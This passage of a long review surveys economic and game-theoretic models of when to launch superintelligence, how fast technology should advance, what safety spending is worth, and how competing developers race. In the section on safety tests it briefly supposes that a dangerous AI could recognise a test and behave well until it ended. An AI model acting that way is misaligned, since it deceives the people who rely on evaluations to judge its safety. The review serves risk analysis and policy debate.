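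In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a new version that puts more emphasis on finding the safest speed. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or speed itself adds enough danger. In the new abstract, they write that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be a limit to how fast the safest rate is, because faster growth lowers state risk but may raise step risk. As long as there is any state risk, the safest growth rate is above zero.

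That rate could still be slower than today's. Suppose a stretch of progress takes fifty years at the present speed. State risk of 0.1 percent a year adds 0.05 to X. Step risk adds 0.0125 and grows in proportion to speed. At m times the present speed, the total is

0.05/m + 0.0125m

This is lowest at m = 2, so humanity should go twice as fast. If state risk is only 0.01 percent a year, the first term becomes 0.005/m and the safest speed is about 63 percent of today's. The safest speed is positive in both cases, but the second requires a substantial slowdown.

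### Speeding up AI is different from speeding up everything

Commentators sometimes treat these results as an argument for faster AI. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, finishing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger, and concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". This reasoning holds for state risk, which grows with time spent exposed, but not for step risk, which comes from taking the steps themselves.

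The basic result also applies only when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and note that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. Trammell told Epoch AI that he had been "led astray" by models in which AI can only move humanity faster or slower along a fixed path.

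Even if AI soon does most research, it may not speed everything up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, bringing new weapons of mass destruction and new tools for dictators in rapid succession. Human institutions might not keep up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first atomic bomb. If technology moved ten times as fast and governments still needed 25 years to agree on a treaty, they would sign it after 250 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

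Suppose there will be ten dangerous inventions. Each has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe until people develop a defence against it, and they can work on only one defence at a time.

| Inventions arrive | Each defence takes | Total years of exposure | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 10 years | 100 | 9.5% |
| One a year | 1 year | 10 | 1.0% |
| One a year | 10 years | 505 | 40% |

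The exposure column adds up the years each invention spends without a defence. If inventions and defences both come ten times as fast, the danger falls by about nine tenths, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result implies. If only the inventions speed up, a backlog of defences builds up and the danger roughly quadruples. Software maintainers already face such a backlog with flaws found by AI.

AI could also help with the defences, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems for later, more capable systems. But they argue that other decisions will come before that help arrives, or will be hard to reverse. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a safety response could come too late if an AI system's values become fixed before people recognise the danger.

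Slowing the most dangerous technologies for even a few years could therefore be worthwhile. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this point about a world where transformative AI may be close, because a delay that short could determine which technologies exist when it arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

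Using AI to speed up defences alone could reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as speeding up everything. If the ten inventions still arrived at a rate of one per decade but each defence took one year, the total exposure would be 10 years and the chance of catastrophe 1 percent, the same as when everything moves ten times as fast.

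## Models of the best time to launch superintelligence

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how fast technology as a whole should advance. Other researchers have studied the narrower question of when to launch a superintelligence, assuming people could do so today or later. The answer depends mainly on which harm from waiting they count. The best wait is often decades if that harm is the small chance that humanity destroys itself in the meantime, but usually a few years or none if it is the ordinary deaths of people now alive.

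### Binder's rule

The simplest model, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), weighs the background hazard against the step risk. Let h be the background hazard and p the step risk, which starts at p₀ and falls at a relative rate r as safety work continues. If humanity launches after t years, it survives both the wait and the launch with probability

e^(−ht) · (1 − p), where p = p₀ · e^(−rt)

A little more waiting has two effects. Safety work lowers the step risk by r·p a year. But the background hazard destroys humanity at a rate of h a year, which wastes the 1 − p chance that the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as r·p is larger than h(1 − p). The two are equal when

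p = h / (h + r)

Humanity should launch when the step risk has fallen to that level, or immediately if it is already lower. The table applies this rule to a step risk that is 10 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. Launching today would give a 90 percent chance of survival in every row.

| Background hazard | Launch when the step risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
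| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 46 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 1% a year | 9.1% | 1 year | 90.05% |

Forecasts and history suggest a background hazard between 0.001 and 0.1 percent a year, so by this rule the wait should be at least 23 years. If the hazard were 1 percent a year, well above that range, waiting would gain almost nothing.

The best wait also depends on r, the rate at which the step risk falls, which nobody has measured. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the best wait is 8 years if the step risk falls by 50 percent a year, 23 years at 10 percent and 38 years at 2.5 percent. If the step risk falls by less than about 0.9 percent a year, launching at once is best, because the background hazard adds danger faster than safety work removes it.

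Launching too late is usually a smaller mistake than launching too early. In the 23-year case, waiting 10 years lowers the chance of survival from 96.7 to 95.4 percent, while waiting 40 years lowers it to 95.9 percent. Each year of delay after the best date lowers the chance by at most 0.1 percentage points, whereas each year a launch is moved ahead of that date can lower it by up to a full point.

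The rule assumes that enough safety work could remove all the danger. If four of the ten percentage points of risk instead come from failures that no amount of work can prevent, further waiting does less good. The best wait then falls from 23 years to 18, and humanity launches at a higher risk of about 5 percent.

If the background hazard never falls, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous it is, because never launching makes eventual extinction certain. That argument fails if people can make the hazard fall toward zero in another way, as richer and more cautious societies do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

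Whoever controls the launch may also face a different hazard than humanity as a whole does. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would launch once the step risk fell to 9 percent, even if humanity should wait until it falls to 1 percent. Safety research could then backfire, because a new method that cut the step risk from 12 to 8 percent might persuade that government to launch decades too soon.

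### Counting ordinary deaths

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses almost the same calculation but replaces the risk of extinction with the risk of individual death. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a constant mortality rate of 2.5 percent a year. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, so mortality falls to about 0.07 percent a year and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years.

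If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching gives people more years of life on average as long as the risk of not surviving it is below about 97 percent. This assumes that people would live another 1,400 years on average if they survive the launch, and another 40 if it never happens.

This doesn't mean people should launch at a risk of 97 percent, or anything near it, if they can wait. Suppose the risk is 90 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Never launching gives an average of 40 more years of life, and launching today gives 140. Waiting about 15 years, until the risk is down to 19 percent, gives about 780 years.

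To find the best date, let m₀ be mortality before the launch and m₁ mortality after it. The launch should take place when

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is Binder's rule with m₀ in place of h, apart from a small correction for deaths after a successful launch. If annual mortality is 2.5 percent before launch and 0.07 percent after, and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the critical level is about 19 percent. A risk of 10 percent is below that level, so the rule favors launching immediately. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, Binder's rule gave a wait of 23 years for a superintelligence with the same launch risk.

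The constant mortality rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. It implies that 22 percent of the people now alive will die in the next ten years, whereas Bostrom's count of daily deaths implies only about 8 percent, or 0.8 percent a year. Most people have decades to live and a low risk of dying soon, so a short delay harms them less than the model suggests. With mortality of 0.8 percent a year before the launch, the critical level is about 7 percent, and the best wait is about four years. It would be slightly shorter in practice, because people's mortality rises as they age. The corrected model still supports a fairly short wait, but no longer supports launching today at a 10 percent risk.

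### What else changes the answer

Bostrom then adds several complications. The table shows the highest risk at which people should launch today under different assumptions. The figures are calculated from his formulas, assuming the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumption | Launch today if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 19% |
| Later years of life count less, at a discount rate of 3% a year | 16% |
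| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 26% |
| The same discount, and life after launch is incomparably better | 35% |
| AI adds only 20 years to life expectancy | 7% |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life ten years from now counts about a quarter less than a year of life today. Most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries away, so discounting shrinks the benefit much more than it shrinks the loss from dying now, which favours a later launch. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because people who discount the future want that better life sooner.

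A better life after the launch affects the best launch time only up to a point. Once people care almost entirely about surviving to reach that life, improving it further hardly changes the best time, because they still have to balance the risk of dying while they wait against the risk of dying in the launch.

People may also value each extra year less when they already expect a long life. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. By a typical estimate from health economics, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, rather than 35 times. The now-or-never threshold then falls from 97 to 93 percent, and the best waits get longer.

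Better medicine would lengthen the best wait much more if it arrived without superintelligence. If it cut mortality before the launch from 2.5 to 0.25 percent a year, the best wait for a 10 percent risk would rise from zero to about 17 years. Bostrom accepts this and thinks weaker AI might help produce such medicine, though clinical trials would slow its arrival.

### Reach AGI quickly, then pause

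A single rate of safety progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom also divides safety research into stages. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and he expects moderate progress. Once they have AGI, he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, because they can test it directly and use it to help with research. He then expects fast progress for about a year, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

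Suppose a newly built AGI carries a 20 percent risk. Three months of work on it cuts the risk to 10 percent, another year cuts it to 7 percent, and after that each year removes only 5 percent of the remaining risk. If 2.5 percent of people die each year, the best time to launch is after the first fifteen months. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about 0.35 percentage points, but more than 2 percent of people would die in that time.

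Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some, speeding up the earlier work is also worthwhile because it brings the productive stage sooner. Carlsmith similarly argues for saving a limited pause for the time when AI can help most with safety.

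The pause is short only because the model includes ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. If the only harm from waiting were a background hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the best pause in the same example would last about 70 more years. The pause would also be longer if the early burst of progress didn't extend to faults that tests can't detect.

When nobody knows how dangerous the system is, people need a launch plan that can change with the evidence, rather than a fixed date. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. The chance that a system fails a safety test equals its risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time. One pass lowers the average estimate from 50 to about 20 percent, and one failure raises it to about 80 percent. People can therefore launch early after several passes and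 keep working on the system after failures.

These tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Passing them would also be weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If it exempts national security, it may move AI work from companies to the military, where outsiders can see less of it. Rules that demand paperwork without reducing the danger could take up researchers' time. Strict enforcement might require powers that a government could later use to control its people.

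The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. A leading developer could pause without any new authority, and the pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up, perhaps after a few months. A government could enforce a longer pause but might keep it in place after the reason for it had gone. An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to continue, which would make it more effective but also more likely to become permanent.

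A pause could become permanent even if nobody intended it to. When the planned date arrived, the people in charge would probably be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors might make the same choice. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one organisation controlled the launch.

He gives no probabilities for these failures, so they don't establish that pausing is worse than not pausing. Many of them are also reasons to design a pause well. His own advice depends on a pause working, because developers who hurry to AGI and then can't stop will launch having done less safety work.

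### How much danger is faster growth worth?

Economists have studied a similar trade-off with wealth as the main benefit of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people use it. He chose the 1 percent only for illustration.

People should keep using this AI as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what they consume in a year, because each percentage point of extinction risk comes with 10 percent more consumption. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. So they should start using the AI, then stop when they are rich enough for that ratio to reach ten. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

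| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the danger is instead 2 percent a year, each percentage point of risk brings only 5 percent more consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right.

Jones also considers a single launch with all the danger at the start, which is closer to the step risk of superintelligence. When γ is 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, because the benefit people can get from consumption is limited. But if AI brought 10 percent growth and also halved mortality, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent. Longer life doesn't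 lose its value the way extra consumption does, and people can compare it directly with the risk of death.

The middle estimate of the step risk, 5 percent, is almost exactly at the limit for growth alone and far below the limit for growth with longer life. A risk within the limit doesn't by itself make today the best launch date. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and to apply his calculation once the risk can fall no further.

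Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, that people discount the future by 3 percent a year, and that γ is 1.5. They find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. If γ is 1, the limit rises to about 45 percent.

The low figure depends heavily on an assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which gives them more than 99 percent of the greatest wellbeing the formula allows, so AI can add almost nothing. If people consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the same method would give an acceptable risk of about 9 percent. Jones avoids this problem by setting the value of life to match what Americans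 pay for safety.

Growiec and Prettner's main figures also leave out any protection AI might give against other existential dangers. In their framework, eliminating a background hazard of 0.01 percent a year would justify a step risk of about 0.3 percent, roughly the same risk that all the extra growth would justify. Eliminating a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would justify about 3 percent. These figures are small because, at a 3 percent discount rate, preventing a catastrophe a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as preventing one today.

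### Paying for safety

Spending on safety, like waiting, can lower the step risk. In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

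The best amount to spend on safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the best policy is to spend 8.3 percent. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best spending level averaged more than 8 percent of GDP.

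He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile in most cases, even if future generations count for nothing. It isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

Growiec and Prettner calculate that people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This assumes that γ is 1 and that AI would otherwise bring 30 percent growth, so people would be giving up most of very large future incomes. The result is much weaker evidence about what governments should spend today than Jones's calculation, which starts from present incomes and prices.

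Jones's exact percentages deserve little confidence because nobody knows how much risk another billion dollars of safety research would remove. The case for spending more than people do now is stronger. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent on work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and 1 percent of US GDP is thousands of times larger.

Spending can also shorten the wait. In the 23-year example from Binder's rule, suppose extra money doubled the rate at which the step risk falls, from 10 to 20 percent a year. The best wait would drop to 15 years and humanity's chance of survival would rise from 96.7 to 98 percent, so people who want superintelligence soon and people who want it to be safe would both gain.

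### Would AI really extend life so far?

Bostrom's results hold only if superintelligence does more than cure a few diseases. If it adds only 20 years to life expectancy, the now-or-never threshold falls from 97 to 33 percent, and the best delay at a 10 percent risk rises from zero to about four years. If it adds no years, people alive today have no medical reason to want an early launch.

Bostrom replies that 1,400 years is cautious, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections or find ways to copy a mind. He may be right about what is possible, but his model also assumes that the treatments reach everyone as soon as the launch succeeds. People who couldn't afford them would share the danger but get little of the benefit.

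### Who gains from an early launch?

Even if everyone received the treatments, the best launch date would vary greatly between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low mortality that Bostrom hopes AI will provide, so launching this year instead of next brings them almost no medical benefit. By his formula, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should accept a risk of up to about 50 percent to launch today.

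Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason to accept the risks of AI, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

Both arguments assume that the worst-off would share in the gains. A small group that controlled a superintelligence might keep most of the benefits or use the system to dominate everyone else. Living under that group's rule could be worse than an ordinary life and death. A model whose only outcomes are long life and extinction leaves out this possibility. Concern for the poor is therefore a reason to settle who will control the system before launching it.

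### What about future people?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes several objections to Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He says its focus on living people is very unlike Bostrom's earlier work, which emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, but Häggström criticises him for publishing this part first, because policymakers may act on it before an impersonal analysis exists.

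It is reasonable to study the interests of living people separately, since governments spend most of their money on them and many philosophers think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody. But the result is sensitive to how much weight future generations get. With Bostrom's figures and a 10 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, waiting becomes better than launching today if all future generations together matter only about 1.2 times as much as the long lives that people now alive could gain.

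Living people may also want humanity to continue for its own sake. Häggström thinks an average person would reject even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it's plausible that many people would refuse.

Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for one another roughly cancel out, since an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want an earlier one for a grandparent's. But this argument covers only concern for particular living people. The wish that there should still be people in a thousand years favours waiting, and no obvious wish for an earlier launch offsets it.

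The economic models have the same gap. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more danger for themselves than for humanity, because their children could survive a parent's death but not human extinction.

### Who should decide?

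Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to heart surgery, but a patient can decline an operation, while a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

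Waiting for consent would also mean accepting deaths that some people would not choose to accept. At the present death rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year wait for a vote, and a successful launch might have prevented some of those deaths. But the survivors could still choose to launch afterwards, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and nothing in it rules out a vote. People could use it to decide how to vote, by comparing the risk of a launch with their own risk of dying while they wait. Without a vote, the choice may fall to a few company executives and political leaders, who Growiec and Prettner suspect are much more willing to gamble than most people.

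## Models of competing developers

Binder's rule and Bostrom's models give a best launch date for someone who controls the launch. But several companies and at least two governments want advanced AI, and if one developer waits for the best date, a rival may launch first. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out what rivals would do.

### Trading safety for speed

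*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later papers build on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

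Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has n teams that don't know how skilled anyone is, including themselves. Skill is spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

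s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, two fully hostile teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five choose 0.2. The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
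| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the risk of disaster, while adding teams usually increases it. Extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

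In every row, the safest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's skill. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay if s is at most Δ/e. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can therefore choose a safety level of up to 0.3 if its rival is fully hostile, or 0.6 if the rival is half as hostile. In a close race, the leader's safety level has to be near zero to stop the second team from overtaking it.

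Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods where skimping on safety gains little. The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of μ and aren't forecasts. In the model, teams choose only once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down, and the only drawback of waiting is the risk of losing.

### The same resources, split among more firms

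Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

In a simple model of a contest, firms with more rivals gain proportionally more from moving resources out of safety and into speed. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals wins at any speed. If one of two equal firms doubles its speed, its chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of a third. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 1/10 to 2/11, an increase of more than four fifths.

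When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each of them. For example, AGI might carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, with success worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and catastrophe worth −100 to every firm. In a race between n equal firms, each then expects 80/n − 20, which is negative when there are more than four firms.

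| Firms | Each firm's expected value if it races | If it drops out and the others continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +20 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | −20 |
| 10 | −12 | −20 |

Dziuda (UChicago Harris, 2026) explains that with ten firms, each would be better off if nobody raced, but a firm that quits by itself gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the catastrophe. Dziuda adds that this may help explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds every firm would let them all stop racing together.

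Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous when it is above. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants it to go well and spends part of any extra money on safety, whereas a firm racing mainly because others are has more reason to spend it on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with two or three.

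Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation among developers, binding commitments to safety and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. But consolidation also concentrates power, which could make it easier for one group to dominate everyone else, and no authority can order American and Chinese developers to merge.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that some firms delay because they would rather learn from a rival's experiments than run their own. This delay is useful when people survive the accidents, but it protects much less against an existential catastrophe, because nobody could use the lesson afterward.

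### Launching at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents the most pessimistic of these models. Two rivals are close to AGI, and the first to launch gets all of the benefit. In the following example, launching costs 10, an aligned AGI is worth 100 to whoever launches it, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, and each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe.

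- Launching first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10, or −130.
- Letting the rival launch first is worth −0.2 × 1,000, or −200.

Launching is a terrible decision by itself but is still 70 better than coming second. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the two figures become −1,930 and −2,000, but the difference is still 70 because the harm from the catastrophe counts equally in both and cancels out.

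In the example, launching first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but a launch has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both sides want to go first even though both expect a loss. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad raises the upper limit to about 2,500 but doesn't change the lower one.

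Tan thinks a smaller AI disaster would not frighten developers into stopping, although some people hope it would. It would mainly raise their estimate of how bad a catastrophe could be, and that number cancels out of their decision. A disaster could even speed up the race. If one side thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent, going first also removes ten percentage points of risk. That reduction is worth 100 if a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, and 1,000 if it means a loss of 10,000, so the side that fears catastrophe most has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan accepts that a disaster could help if it led governments to change the rewards.

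The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a developer waits, the rival launches anyway with the same chance of success. But AGI becomes safer over time in his model, so a rival that launches later should have a better chance of success. If a delay raised that chance from 80 to 95 percent, waiting would be worth −50 in the example, much better than −130. And if waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, neither side would lose anything. Tan has therefore shown only that launching first is better than coming second to an equally dangerous launch, not that a race is impossible to deter.

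Tan suggests two ways to change the rewards. One is a penalty paid only by the side that launches. To make that side as cautious as someone who cared about both sides, the penalty would have to be twice the loss each side would suffer in the catastrophe. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, so developers would put up the money beforehand and forfeit it if they launched without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up that much, though a smaller deposit would still help.

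The other is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need a guaranteed 49 percent of it. Companies in one country could arrange that by contract, but rival states would find it much harder, especially if AGI made the winner strong enough to ignore its promises.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier arms-control example, in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does. Whether that description is accurate depends on how large the shared risk is.

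The table gives state A's payoffs in a simple race with state B, and B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. Winning is worth 10, losing −10, and a catastrophe −100 to both. If both states hold back, each gets 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Only A builds | Only B builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 8.9 | −10.9 | −1 |
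| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −5 |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −28 | −20 |

At 1 or 5 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, A would still build if it expected B to build, because −20 is better than −28. But if B holds back, A does best by holding back too, because the prize isn't worth risking its own destruction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Once each developer expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to build.

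With these payoffs, restraint becomes stable when the risk exceeds about 9 percent. In general, it is stable when the risk times the harm of a catastrophe exceeds the chance of success times the value of winning. At 5 percent, the middle estimate of the step risk, a catastrophe has to be more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. A government that cares about its citizens' lives should easily conclude that it is. The same may be true of a government that thinks defeat would mean permanent subjugation, because the harm of losing doesn't affect whether it should build when its rival holds back.

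How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on both the risk and how bad losing would be. At a risk of 20 percent, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that B will. At a risk of 10 percent, that chance must be more than 90 percent. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, the threshold at a risk of 20 percent would rise from 40 to about 57 percent. Good verification therefore matters most when the risk is only moderately high or when each side greatly fears losing.

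*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or faster with less attention to risk. Cooperation becomes more stable when the countries think the harms of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, although they may still race. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. New weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse, but adding an existential risk that accumulates over time could make cooperation possible.

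Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They begin with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one does. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1, because racing raises the risks of war, misuse and loss of control. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, since a side that races alone still gets 4. But they also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, so they lower that 4 to 3. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. To stop a race, each side therefore has to believe that it would gain nothing by racing alone, as well as that a race would be a disaster for everyone.

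Tan's model and the papers on cooperation disagree less than they seem to. Tan looks only at what A should do if B is going to launch, and in that column of the table A should build at every level of risk shown. The papers also consider that B might stop. A disaster that raised both governments' estimate of the risk from 5 to 20 percent would make no difference in Tan's model, but in the table it would make restraint stable.

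### When each side can watch the other

Real developers can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model these repeated choices in two papers.

The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that the danger comes from advancing the technology and that a firm that stops can't restart. When the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stopped advancing, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will stop too.

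That reasoning fails if firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing, because a firm that stops may lose a great deal before its rival finds out. Both may therefore continue until disaster is certain. The reasoning also fails if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. They always race to disaster when trust is low, and may stop immediately or never when it is moderate. With moderate trust, faster monitoring can even do harm at first, since it tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped.

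In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger begins when the most advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. In this model, only racing is stable if the danger is small, both racing and pacing are stable if it is moderate, and only pacing is stable if it is large. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't always eliminate racing, even when safety progresses almost as fast as capabilities can.

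A risk of a few percent could be too low to make profit-seeking firms slow down but still far too high for humanity. In the model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Executives who also care about their families and everyone else would slow down at a lower risk.

The second paper also finds that pacing is harder when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' result that ignorance is safest concerns a different kind of knowledge. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn who is ahead and can respond only by cutting safety. In the later models, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace and can reward it by slowing down themselves.

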